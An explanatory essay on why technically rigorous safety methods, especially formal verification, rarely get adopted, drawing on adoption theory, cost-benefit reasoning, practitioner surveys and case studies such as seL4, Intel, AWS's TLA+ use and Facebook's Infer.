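# Why Technically Sophisticated Safety Proposals Fail to Get Adopted by Practitioners

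## What does it mean for a safety proposal to be adopted?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Its researchers publish testing methods, design principles and sometimes whole plans for a safer kind of system, hoping that practitioners, the people who build or run the systems, will use them. Practitioners often do not, and some of the most rigorous proposals have the fewest users. This pattern has a longer history in software engineering.

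Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run, are a good example. A mistake in a compiler can silently break a correct program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers for the language C on randomly generated programs. The testers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the compilers' developers. One compiler, CompCert, did better because its developers had proved mathematically that its central translation steps preserve a program's meaning. According to a passage quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), the testers had spent about six CPU-years on CompCert by early 2011 without finding a case where its development version produced wrong code.

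The proof worked, yet *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) still describes industrial use of this kind of proof as limited. Most programmers settle for ordinary testing, where they run the code on chosen inputs and check the results, even though this only shows how the program behaves on those inputs. In 2020, 87% of developers had tests in their projects, according to *Testing*, a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

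CompCert is a product of formal methods, techniques that describe a system in mathematical language and then prove, or exhaustively check, that it has certain properties. Such a proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. The proof can establish only that the code matches the specification, not that the specification is right. Hillel Wayne, in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods*, counts finding the right specification among the biggest challenges in the field. This is probably even harder in alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, because people's intentions are much harder to write down exactly than the meaning of a C program.

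### Four stages, and the gap between them

Adoption means regular use of a method in real work. Everett Rogers, whose 1962 book shaped research on how new practices spread, defined it similarly as "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available" (quoted in Trahan, 2024, *Diffusion of innovations*). Much of what people call adoption falls short of this. A practitioner first learns that a method exists, and may then try it on something small. The organisation may buy the licence or announce the policy. Regular use comes last, if at all.

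The adoption rate depends on which stage is counted. Suppose that of 100 companies, 80 have heard of a method, 40 have tried it, 30 have bought it and 8 use it every week. Adoption is 30% if we count purchases and 8% if we count weekly use. Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, called the difference between acquisition and deployment the assimilation gap, and found one in each of the three software technologies they examined. They warn against concluding from sales data that a technology will become widely used.

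Survey estimates of adoption also depend on who responds. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, received 216 responses, 180 of them from people who had applied formal methods in at least one domain. That proportion, five in six, may not hold for engineers in general, because the researchers recruited through specialist groups and mailing lists as well as their own contacts. Of the respondents, 72% had used the methods in an academic setting. Half had used them in practice as an engineer or consultant, some perhaps only once.

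### What potential adopters perceive

Some innovations spread in five years and others take several decades. Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983) explains much of the difference by five attributes, all defined by how the potential adopter sees the innovation. Relative advantage is how much better people think it is than what it replaces, whether in money, convenience or prestige. Compatibility is how well it seems to fit their values, past experience and needs. Complexity, which slows adoption, is how difficult they find it to understand and use. Trialability is how far they can experiment with it on a limited scale. Every Iowa farmer in a 1943 study adopted hybrid seed corn by trying it on a partial basis first. Observability is how easily other people can see the results. Solar panels on a roof are easy to see, and a typical Californian owner in 1979 had shown the equipment to about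 six peers.

Proof is harder to try in small amounts than testing, regardless of its total price. *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, an account from Galois, a company that carries out proof projects for clients, reports that the client usually pays for definitions, then for lemmas (intermediate results), and sees little benefit until somebody finishes the main theorem. A tester can write a few tests, probably find a few bugs straight away, and then write a few more.

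The benefits of preventive measures are hard to observe, because success means that an accident doesn't happen. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, attributes the slow spread of these measures partly to their delayed rewards. Engineers can see a benefit immediately if an advocate uses a formal method to find a bug in a system they already run, or shows them how it finds a bug they have since fixed. That may be why Computer Things' *How to convince engineers that formal methods is cool* recommends only these two pitches as consistently effective.

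Research on office computing produced a more compact theory, the technology acceptance model, which predicts use from two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how much a person believes a system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how much they believe it would be free of effort. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) developed questionnaires for both and tested them on 152 users of four programs. The correlations were as follows, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

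| | Self-reported current use (first study) | Self-predicted future use (second study) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Usefulness was the better predictor both times. Davis's further analysis suggested that ease of use may increase use largely by making a system seem more useful. "Use" in both columns is self-reported.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler applied the model to formal methods and concluded that their respondents saw the methods as useful but hard to use. They inferred usefulness from the respondents' intention to use formal methods more in future, and difficulty from how tough the respondents rated obstacles such as scaling up to large systems. Most of the respondents already knew formal methods, so their intention to use them more is fairly weak evidence about everybody else.

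Both theories describe what people believe about a method, so neither can show that it works. Rogers's book gives the example of bottle feeding, which manufacturers advertised to poor families as modern and healthy. Parents perceived an advantage and adopted it, and in many developing countries the share of bottle-fed babies rose from 5% to more than half. Many of those families had no clean water for the formula and could not afford enough powder, and bottle feeding contributed directly to infant diarrhoea, the leading cause of infant deaths there.

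### A decision rule

What a developer will do with these perceptions can be put as a simple inequality. A developer adopts a method when

**private benefit + avoided penalty > cost + delay**

All four terms are the developer's own estimates. Private benefit covers only what the developer receives, such as fewer repairs or more sales. The avoided penalty is a fine or a lost certification, multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Cost includes training and staff as well as money, and delay is what the developer loses by releasing later. Galois works from much the same idea, that each client has a break-even line and projects below it do not happen.

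In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company is about to release a system that has a 2% chance of causing an accident with $100 million of damage in its first year. A rigorous verification method would halve that chance, saving society an average of $1 million. The company expects to bear only 5% of any damage, so its share of that saving is $50,000, and it would save another $100,000 on repairs. Verification would cost $300,000 and delay the release by three weeks, with each week of delay costing $50,000.

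| Situation (invented figures) | Private benefit | Avoided penalty | Cost | Delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $150,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $150,000 | Refuse |
| 70% chance of a $500,000 fine for going without | $150,000 | $350,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | Adopt |
| Company pays for 40% of any damage | $500,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $150,000 | Adopt |
| Better tools cut the work and the wait | $150,000 | $0 | $80,000 | $50,000 | Adopt |

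In the first row, the company rejects a method that would leave society, including the company, $650,000 better off. It could make this choice even if nobody there were ignorant or lazy. It would still reject the method if the cost and the delay were both halved, because the total cost of $225,000 would exceed the company's own benefit of $150,000.

Refusal can also be right for everybody. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues this about the security advice experts give computer users. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the loss averages just under one second per user per day, so any precaution that takes each user longer than that per day wastes more time than the attack. Herley adds that banks absorb almost all the direct losses from online fraud, so users have even less reason to make the effort. Users who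 reject such advice look from the outside just like the invented company, since both ignore the experts, but only the company's refusal makes society poorer.

### Five explanations for disuse

When practitioners leave a safety proposal alone, five explanations compete, and they put the trouble in different parts of the inequality.

The proposal may be unfinished or wrong, in which case there is no real benefit to weigh. The evidence to look for is a working case, in which someone, possibly the inventors, has fully applied the method to a real system and outside testing has confirmed the promised result. CompCert meets this standard, and so does proving an operating-system kernel correct, which the seL4 project has done. If even willing and well-funded people cannot complete a proposal, what adopting it would require and how it is presented hardly matter yet.

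A proposal may instead work but cost too much. If so, use should rise when the price falls and nothing else changes, and the first users should be organisations with a lot of money or a lot to lose. Galois points out that research funding paid for both seL4 and CompCert. We therefore know that such systems can be built, but not whether an ordinary client would pay for one.

Poor fit is harder to buy off. The tool may not support the team's programming language, or a proof may break whenever somebody changes the code. The typical sign is a tool that people praise, could have for nothing, and still do not use. *SoK* (2026) found something close to this in surveys of practitioners who work with zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The practitioners rated some security tools as helpful. The main barriers to adoption were the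 cost of integration, narrow language coverage and the effort of writing specifications. (Integration cost could count as cost or as fit, and real cases will often blur the two.)

Sometimes the method works, fits and is affordable, but someone other than the developer benefits. In that case, making the developer bear more of the losses, through legal liability or customers who insist on safety, should increase use even if the method and its price stay the same. Galois recounts a conversation with a leader at a maker of high-assurance systems who saw no benefit in better correctness technology, because the company did not win or lose sales on reliability or security. The company's problem was compliance testing, which was tedious manual work it had to complete before it could sell the product.

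That story also supports the remaining explanation, that nobody required the method. If a requirement drives adoption, use should jump when the rule takes effect, mostly among the firms it covers, and fade if nobody enforces it. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that regulators were only a minor motive for using formal methods. But they also report that the relevant standards do not formally require these methods, even at the highest safety levels, so their finding cannot show what effect a requirement would have.

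Asking practitioners for their reasons is of limited help. Rogers warns in his book that some adopters cannot say why they took up a new idea and that others will not. Cases where only one term changes are better evidence, but they are rare. There may also be no single reason for a decision. The invented company refuses because the method is expensive, outsiders get most of the benefit, and no law requires it. A large enough change in any one of these would reverse its decision.

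Advocates of a neglected proposal are likely to overlook the possibility that it was not good enough, and they can find some encouragement in the slow adoption of citrus to prevent scurvy. In 1601, as Rogers tells it, the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. Most of them stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. James Lind confirmed the effect of citrus in 1747, but the British Navy did not adopt it until 1795.

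Rogers's next example is the Dvorak typewriter keyboard, which he presents as another innovation with "obvious and proven advantages" that typists did not adopt. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that the QWERTY layout is inferior. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, the Navy experiments that had seemed to favour Dvorak were biased at best. Rogers made this mistake in a book that criticises researchers at length for "pro-innovation bias", the assumption that an innovation is good and should be adopted. Fichman (2004), in *Going Beyond the Dominant Paradigm for Information Technology Innovation Research*, found that assumption still dominant in research on information technology two decades later. Lemon juice and the Dvorak keyboard both went unused for decades, so no one could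 have judged from disuse alone which of them worked.

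## Why did most software engineers not take up formal methods?

To prove a program correct, someone has to write a specification, describe the program in a form that a proof tool can process, prove that this description meets the specification, and repair the proof whenever the program changes. Even a routine that sorts a list of numbers requires all four steps.

An engineer's first try at the specification might be that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. Suppose the program is insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and slots each into its place in a growing list. The engineer models it with two mathematical functions. One is insert(x, L), which puts x just before the first number in L that is not smaller than x, or at the end if there is no such number. The other is the sorting function itself:

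sort(empty list) = empty list

sort(x followed by L) = insert(x, sort(L))

The model leaves things out, such as what happens if the computer runs out of memory, and the proof will not cover them.

The proof starts from the shortest list and works up. An empty list is in order. If a list is in order and the program inserts x, the result is in order too, because everything before x is smaller and everything after it is at least as large. So if the program can sort every list of n numbers, it can sort every list of n + 1, and therefore a list of any length. Most people would accept that argument, but a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof, also needs the steps people skip, such as the fact that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c then a ≤ c.

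Suppose an engineer specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list is in order. The engineer might add that every number in the input must appear in the output, and vice versa, but a program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The correct condition is that every number occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input. A proof assistant would accept a valid proof against any of the three versions, because it cannot check which one the engineer meant.

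Then a colleague replaces insertion sort with a faster algorithm. The specification can stay, but the argument about inserting x no longer applies, so the engineer has to rewrite most of the proof.

This effort can be worthwhile even for sorting. *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice* (Huisman, Gurov and Malkis) gives the example of Timsort, a widely used sorting algorithm that researchers found to be incorrect when they tried to verify it. With larger systems, the specification alone can take years. *Formal Methods* (Lines, 2021) describes how three people at Britain's National Physical Laboratory spent three years on a formal description of one communications protocol. The description grew too large for every tool they tried, and most of the tools could not even read all of it in. The team could check it only by comparing it with the English text by hand, though they found more and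 more problems in the English as they went.

### The 1979 attack on program proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was "bound to fail". They began with mathematics, where, in their view, a published proof does little on its own to convince mathematicians that a theorem is true. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group backed off only when a third group produced another proof that supported the American result.

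They argued that a theorem becomes believable as other mathematicians explain it to each other, referee it, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in further proofs. This gives them many chances to find a mistake.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it and reusing its ideas, and that this would not happen with proofs of programs. Such proofs are long and shallow, so nobody would read them, and each applies to a single program, so nobody would borrow from them. The paper accepted that people might spend any amount on verifying air-traffic control or missile systems, but doubted that anyone could force himself to read the resulting proof.

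De Millo and colleagues also raised objections that had nothing to do with readers. Requirements begin as informal wishes, so the step from wish to specification can never be formal. Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The French national railway's payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. And real programs change all the time, so a proof of one version might not carry over to another that differs by a single line. Advocates of verification hoped to prove small algorithms first and then assemble large systems from them. De Millo and colleagues replied that this would not scale, any more than looking after one sleeping child for an hour scales up to raising a family of ten.

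At least one practitioner was grateful for the advice, though the evidence is a single letter. In *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a manager of business computing, thanked the magazine that had published the paper and called it the first article he had enjoyed there since 1973. He wrote that its practical value to him was that it explained why he should not look for correctness proofs of his company's programs.

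The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later wrote that the paper made some excellent observations but came to some wrong conclusions. His main complaint was that it gave readers a false choice between sensible engineers who ignore verification completely and an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive advocates defended, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

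A more direct reply is that nobody needs to read a proof that a machine can check. With a proof assistant, people only have to read the specification and trust the program that checks the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that this program is a small, verified piece of code, and that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it.

De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns several hours later to find a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that this message would never appear for a real program, because every complex human artefact has flaws. When they wrote, they could still say that nobody had verified a working system. The strongest version of their argument, that real programs cannot be verified, has since failed, because researchers have verified the CompCert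 compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel.

They also argued that a "VERIFIED" message would not be worth much, because a programmer who saw it would know that the program matched its specification, but not how it would behave outside the limits the specification assumed. That objection still holds, and machine checking makes it more important, because the specification is now the part people must get right by reading and discussing it. One person interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* found that "specifications are harder to understand than the code".

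### What the seL4 proof cost

A kernel is the core of an operating system, the part that controls which programs may use the processor and the memory. The seL4 kernel is deliberately small. By 2009, according to Kleppmann, it consisted of 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines written for the proof assistant Isabelle. That works out as follows:

8,700 lines of code ÷ 20 person-years = 435 lines of code per person-year

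200,000 lines of proof ÷ 8,700 lines of code ≈ 23 lines of proof per line of code

In 1979, De Millo and colleagues imagined a verifier that produced about 67 lines of proof per line of program, which overestimated the length of proofs by a factor of three.

If a person-year costs $200,000 (an invented figure), the proof cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of code. A program of 100,000 lines would need 230 person-years and $46 million, assuming that effort grows only in proportion to length. The proof must also be repaired when the code changes. If repair takes as much work per line as the original proof, a team that rewrote 5% of the kernel every year (435 lines) would need one full-time proof specialist. Repair could take less work, because much of the old proof may survive, or more, because changing one line can break proofs about other lines.

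Kleppmann concludes that for most systems the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the expected cost of proving them absent. He thinks part of the reason is that users bear the cost of bugs, not developers. But he adds that verification would still be very expensive for a developer who did bear it. In the terms of the decision rule, the private benefit is small, and the cost is so large that even a much bigger private benefit might not be enough. (These are 2009 prices, and AI has since begun to bring them down.)

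The seL4 figure also limits how much a lack of training can explain. Kleppmann says this kind of proof needs PhD-level training, so the people who did it were not beginners. They also had a working proof assistant, and the proof still took twenty person-years.

### What people say the barriers are

Researchers have been asking about the barriers to formal methods for more than 30 years. Austin and Parkin published an early survey in 1993 for the National Physical Laboratory, which wanted to know why industry had been so slow to accept the methods. Lines reports the survey's figures. Austin and Parkin sent out 800 questionnaires, got 444 back and used 111 of those in the results. The questions were open-ended. Asked how they would consider using formal methods, 89% of respondents mentioned writing specifications and only 39% mentioned proofs. The most common barrier, mentioned by 43%, was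 that tools were not available. Asked for remedies, 41% wanted universities to teach the subject, and 8% suggested guidelines, legislation or accreditation to enforce its use.

Complaints about tools appear in nearly all the surveys of that decade, according to a review by Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009) in *Verification and Formal Methods*. They also quote an exception, a 1993 study of 12 industrial applications in which Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston concluded that tool support had so far been neither necessary nor sufficient for success. The projects in that study had gone ahead, and the people working on them had evidently managed with poor tools.

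A group at the University of Virginia was more sceptical of the usual reasons: that formal methods lengthen development, need difficult mathematics, lack adequate tools and do not work with other software. Gibble, Knight and colleagues (1997), in *Formal Verification*, wrote that there was "little empirical evidence" that any of these reasons was valid. The group tried out the methods instead of sending out another questionnaire. As DeJong, Gibble and colleagues (1997) describe in *Formal Specifications*, they specified a preliminary version of a nuclear reactor control system in three notations: Z, PVS (which comes with its own proof assistant) and statecharts, a kind of diagram. Then they judged each notation against a list of criteria.

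The researchers based their criteria on what software developers do all day and tied each one to a specific development activity. Earlier evaluations had focused more on the theoretical qualities of a notation and, in their opinion, had missed many of the practical flaws. They found potential benefits, but also practical requirements that the methods did not meet, and concluded that many impediments to routine use remained. So the sceptics also found real barriers, and their evidence is mainly about how well the methods fit developers' work. That evidence comes from only one system, specified by university researchers, who may have struggled with different things than a company's engineers would.

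For *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (2013), Jennifer Davis and her colleagues interviewed 31 people in the American aerospace industry, including 14 experts and 9 novices. They came from nine organisations, among them NASA, Boeing, the US Army and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Eleven worked for Davis's own employer, Rockwell Collins. The interviewees gave 120 answers to an open question about current barriers, especially in their own organisations. They mentioned education most often, in 27 comments from 20 people, followed by tools and then what Davis called the industrial environment, which included schedules, contracts and staff changes. In seven comments, interviewees said that decision makers did not see the advantage of formal methods over testing.

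Some of the barriers were specific to aviation. In *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, which its abstract calls "informal", interviewees said that companies got no credit towards certification for using formal methods, and that the authorities were reluctant to change. In the terms used earlier, the avoided penalty was zero. Jennifer Davis, one of the paper's co-authors, thought that a decision at the top to use formal methods could overcome most of the barriers related to cost, certification and the way companies run their projects. Only four suggestions, though, were to require formal methods in new contracts.

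Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed 216 respondents between August 2017 and March 2019. On the whole, respondents saw formal methods as useful but hard to use. They planned to use the methods more in industrial roles, while academic use looked flat. They also rated seven obstacles. Excluding "don't know" answers, 67% called scaling up to large systems a tough challenge, 52% said the same of skills and education, and 37% said it of keeping verification results up to date as a system changes, the lowest share of the seven. Austin and Parkin's report does not mention scaling up. Perhaps people in the early 1990s had not got far enough with formal methods to run into the problem, or had smaller systems in mind.

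Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) invited 170 leading experts to answer *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, and 130 replied, including three Turing Award winners. Of the respondents, 64% called the impact of formal methods on industrial software a partial success and 29% a partial failure. 68% said the methods were ready for extensive use in industry "only to a limited extent". Most thought the methods paid for themselves, but usually in the medium or long term.

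The experts could tick up to 12 reasons for limited adoption from a list of 18. The table shows a selection.

| Limiting factor | Share of experts who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limits and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Poor integration into the industrial design process | 66.9% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
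| Companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| Poor integration into standard certification | 46.9% |
| Other approaches to quality work better | 13.1% |
| Formal methods focus on the wrong problems | 7.7% |

The experts mostly blamed training, tools, managers and companies, and very few blamed formal methods themselves. They may be right, but people who have spent their careers on a method are probably not the best judges of whether it solves the wrong problem. One anonymous comment was closer to the economic explanation: "companies get away with the consequences of their bad development".

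For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, three researchers at ETH Zurich interviewed 30 users of deductive verification, the kind of proof described at the start of this section, and analysed 29 of the interviews. They asked about one success and one failure in detail, then about the hardest parts of the work and the main barriers to wider use. Nineteen of the 29 said the need for expertise held adoption back. That answer was familiar, but the interviews also revealed two problems that earlier surveys had barely covered.

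The first was proof maintenance, which 12 people raised. Engineers had to update proofs as the code changed, and some proofs were also unstable. One interviewee said that "you slightly tweak a definition, then you have random proofs breaking". In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, maintenance worried people least, but the respondents used many different methods. Of those who had used theorem proving in practice, 42% rated maintenance as tough, compared with 26% of those who had used temporal logic, a notation for how a system behaves over time. Maintenance is probably a serious problem for proof but a minor one for formal methods in general.

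The other problem was weak control over automation. Many modern verifiers hand each claim to a solver, a program that searches for a proof without human help. This saves a lot of work, but when the solver fails to find a proof, the user has to work out whether the cause is a bug in the program, the solver's search or the verification tool itself. Nine interviewees described their tools as black boxes, and sixteen complained about speed. One said that a solver with too much information to consider could no longer prove that one plus one equals two. Another objection was to the output, with one interviewee recalling engineering teams that refused to accept automatically generated code because it looked horrible and no human would write it.

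### How far to trust the surveys

How often people mention cost depends heavily on how the researchers asked.

| Survey | How people answered | Cost as a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Austin and Parkin | In their own words | 24% mentioned increased costs |
| Jennifer Davis | In their own words | 5 of 120 comments |
| Gleirscher and Marmsoler | Rated seven listed obstacles | Not listed; 4 people added resources themselves |
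| Garavel and colleagues | Ticked up to 12 of 18 reasons | 26.9% ticked "too costly", with no perceived immediate added value |
| *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* | One-hour interviews | 10 of 29 raised costs and benefits |

The low numbers may understate the importance of cost. "Engineers lack training" and "the tools are immature" are partly complaints about cost, since a company can pay for training and better tools. A respondent who ticks one of those boxes may be describing the same expense as someone who writes "too expensive".

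A bigger problem is that most software engineers have never used formal methods, and these studies hardly include them. Jennifer Davis chose people and organisations with a known interest in formal methods or experience of them. Garavel and colleagues invited only experts. The ETH researchers interviewed 30 people, of whom 17 helped develop tools they used and only three described themselves as software developers or proof engineers. Woodcock and colleagues collected data on 54 industrial projects that they knew had used formal methods, and called their own sample "highly biased".

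In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, respondents who had not used formal methods, or did not plan to, were the least likely to rate the obstacles as tough and the most likely to answer "don't know". More experienced respondents were significantly more likely to say that scaling up was tough. If these obstacles were what kept people away, non-users should be the ones who worry about them. People seem instead to discover the obstacles after they start, and something else seems to stop most engineers from starting. The group of non-users was small, though, so this evidence is limited.

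Naming a barrier also doesn't show that removing it would increase use. Education is the best example because it keeps ranking near the top of the barriers people name. Austin and Parkin also surveyed higher education, and Lines reports that 57 of the 60 institutions or departments that replied were already teaching formal methods. Those that taught the subject were probably more likely to reply. Even so, plenty of courses included formal methods in the early 1990s, and twenty years later the aerospace interviewees still put education first. Graduates may forget formal methods because no employer asks them to use them. In that case, the lack of trained engineers is partly a result of low adoption, and more teaching alone would do little to increase use.

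The evidence on tools is less clear. According to Jennifer Davis, five to ten years of work had greatly improved their performance and the complexity they could handle by 2013, but most research money was still going into scaling them up and handling new types of problem, and none into fixing their outdated interfaces and poor integration. In 2025, 13 of the 29 ETH interviewees still described the tools as immature. Nobody has really tested whether more engineers would adopt tools that were pleasant to use and fitted into their normal work.

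The surveys also mix very different methods. Jennifer Davis counted static code analysis, which looks for errors in a program without running it, as a formal method alongside theorem proving. A lack of training could well explain why an engineer has never tried an automatic analyser, but it is a much less convincing explanation for not spending 20 person-years on a proof.

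## Where did formal methods win regular users, and what was different there?

Intel spent about 20 person-years verifying one part of its Core i7 processor, roughly as much labour as the seL4 proof took, as a normal step in developing a commercial product. The company already knew how expensive a mistake could be. In 1994 it emerged that its Pentium chip divided some numbers wrongly. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to 16 missing entries in the chip's lookup table for division, five of which could trigger wrong answers. Intel considered the problem very minor, but after weeks of bad publicity it agreed to replace the chips. Its 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million.

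### Chips and trains

Testing cannot rule out this kind of fault. An instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible pairs of inputs. Even at one pair per cycle, a Core i7 running at its launch speed of 2.66 GHz would need about 10^31 years to test them all.

Intel's engineers use symbolic simulation instead. An ordinary simulator feeds particular numbers into a model of the circuit, whereas a symbolic one feeds in variables and computes a formula for each output. If the inputs to an AND gate are a and b, the output is the formula "a and b", which covers all four combinations of 0 and 1 at once. The engineers then check that the circuit's output formulas agree with the specification.

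On the Pentium 4, launched in 2000, this and similar work found just over 100 of the 7,855 logic bugs that Intel recorded before it made the first chips. The engineers believed that their other checks at that stage would have missed about 20 of them. One was a multiplication error that random inputs would trigger about once in 5 × 10^20 tries.

For the Core i7, Intel went further and largely replaced testing with proof in the execution cluster, the part of the chip that carries out calculations. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that five to eight specialists worked on it at any time and covered more than 2,700 instructions. Three bugs still reached the first chips, the fewest for any cluster, and two more got past the proofs but turned up in tests of the whole chip. Three of the five escaped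 because the specification was wrong, and two because the team had not finished the relevant proofs in time.

How Intel used proof also affected whether it looked worth paying for. Kaivola and colleagues point out that when a team adds proof on top of full testing, the tests find most of the bugs and get most of the credit. On the Core i7, proof replaced testing that would have needed a team of similar size, perhaps slightly smaller. At the invented salary of $200,000 used earlier, the work would have cost $4 million, less than 1% of the Pentium charge. Intel would have paid for another recall itself, so no outsider had to persuade it to care about preventing one.

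Intel used formal verification regularly. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) say that arithmetic has been a focus of formal verification there ever since the division bug, and *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) calls the verification of execution engines standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects over two decades.

Railways are the other classic success. In the B method, engineers first describe what the software must guarantee, for example that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. They then rewrite this description in steps, each closer to a program, and prove at each step that the new version still satisfies the previous one. Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which has run without drivers since 1998, uses safety software developed this way. A mistake could kill passengers, and the operator needs approval before it can run trains. A European standard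 for railway software, EN 50128, recognises formal methods, so the rules may have helped adoption here, unlike at Intel.

### Models of designs at Amazon

Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has used formal methods since 2011 on systems that change all the time. Its engineers wrote models in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave. Leslie Lamport, who had answered the 1979 attack on program proofs, designed the language. A model describes a system's design rather than its code, usually in a few hundred lines. A program called a model checker then searches every state the model can reach for one that breaks a stated property.

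Suppose two servers each add a sale to a shared total. Each reads the total, then writes back that total plus its sale. These four steps can happen in six orders. In two of them, one server finishes before the other starts, and the total is right. In the other four, both servers read the old total, and the final total omits one sale. If each server takes ten steps instead of two, there are 184,756 possible orders. A model checker tries all of them, including bad ones that ordinary tests may never hit.

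*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes a subtle bug in DynamoDB, a database that copies customers' data across several data centres. The engineer who had designed its copying and recovery mechanisms learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed model in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps. The bug had gone unnoticed through design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing.

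The engineers who promoted TLA+ inside Amazon at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". They called their presentation "Debugging Designs" and described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". A team working on S3, Amazon's storage service, asked for help immediately after seeing the presentation. The team had been about to write its own program to explore possible executions, so TLA+ saved it that work. By 2015, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and managers set aside time for it in their annual plans. Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) later put the total at dozens of projects.

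The 2015 article reported that engineers at every level could learn TLA+ and get useful results in two to three weeks, some by studying on evenings and weekends. The first volunteers were probably unusually keen. Brooker and Desai write in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that as use spread, many engineers struggled with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than programming. AWS therefore turned to P, an existing language in which engineers describe a design as communicating state machines, a model they already knew. AWS has developed P since 2019, and teams behind several of its flagship products now use it.

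Formal methods also helped engineers make systems faster, a more visible benefit than preventing accidents. Engineers could try risky changes on the model first and keep the ones that passed. Brooker and Desai report that modelling one database protocol showed engineers how to commit a transaction in 1.5 network round trips instead of two. In another case, a proof let AWS safely use optimisations that raised the throughput of an encryption routine by up to 94%.

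AWS has gone furthest in hiding the mathematics in a tool for its customers. Customers write policies that control who may open their data, and these policies can interact in confusing ways. The original tool checked a policy against a specification of acceptable access, which somebody had to write. Amazon's developers decided that most customers would never write one, so the newer service, IAM Access Analyzer, lists who outside the customer's organisation has access, and the customer only has to say whether each result is intended. According to the University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, one of the solvers behind this and other Amazon tools handles about a billion calls a day. Machines make those calls, so the figure doesn't show how many customers act on the results.

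### Infer: the same analysis delivered in two ways

Infer is a static analyser that came out of academic research on proving programs correct. Facebook bought the start-up behind it in 2013. The tool looks for particular kinds of error, such as code that will crash because it uses a missing value.

Infer analyses one procedure at a time. Suppose a procedure looks up a user and returns either a record or nothing. Infer summarises that behaviour automatically, so the programmer doesn't have to write a specification. If an engineer then writes code that calls the procedure and reads the user's name without checking that there is a record, Infer uses the summary to report a possible crash. When somebody changes one file, Infer doesn't need to analyse the whole program again, so it can usually respond within about 15 minutes, while analysing the whole app can take more than an hour.

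At first, Facebook's team ran Infer every night on the entire Android codebase. They looked through the list of issues by hand and assigned 20 to 30 to the developers they thought best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none of these, even though the team had worked hard to reduce false alarms and believed the rate was under 20%.

The team then had Infer comment on each change when a developer submitted it for code review, alongside colleagues' comments. It reported only problems the change had introduced. The share of issues developers fixed rose from near zero to more than 70%, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same.

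| How developers received the reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|
| Overnight run, with issues assigned to developers | Near 0% |
| Comments during code review | Over 70% |
| Comments during code review, at the tool's public release | About 80% |
| Comments on concurrency errors, to March 2018 | About 50% |

Facebook gave the 80% figure when it released the tool to the public. Developers fixed a smaller share of the reported concurrency errors, which depend on the order in which parts of a program run, but they said they valued those reports because such errors are hard to track down.

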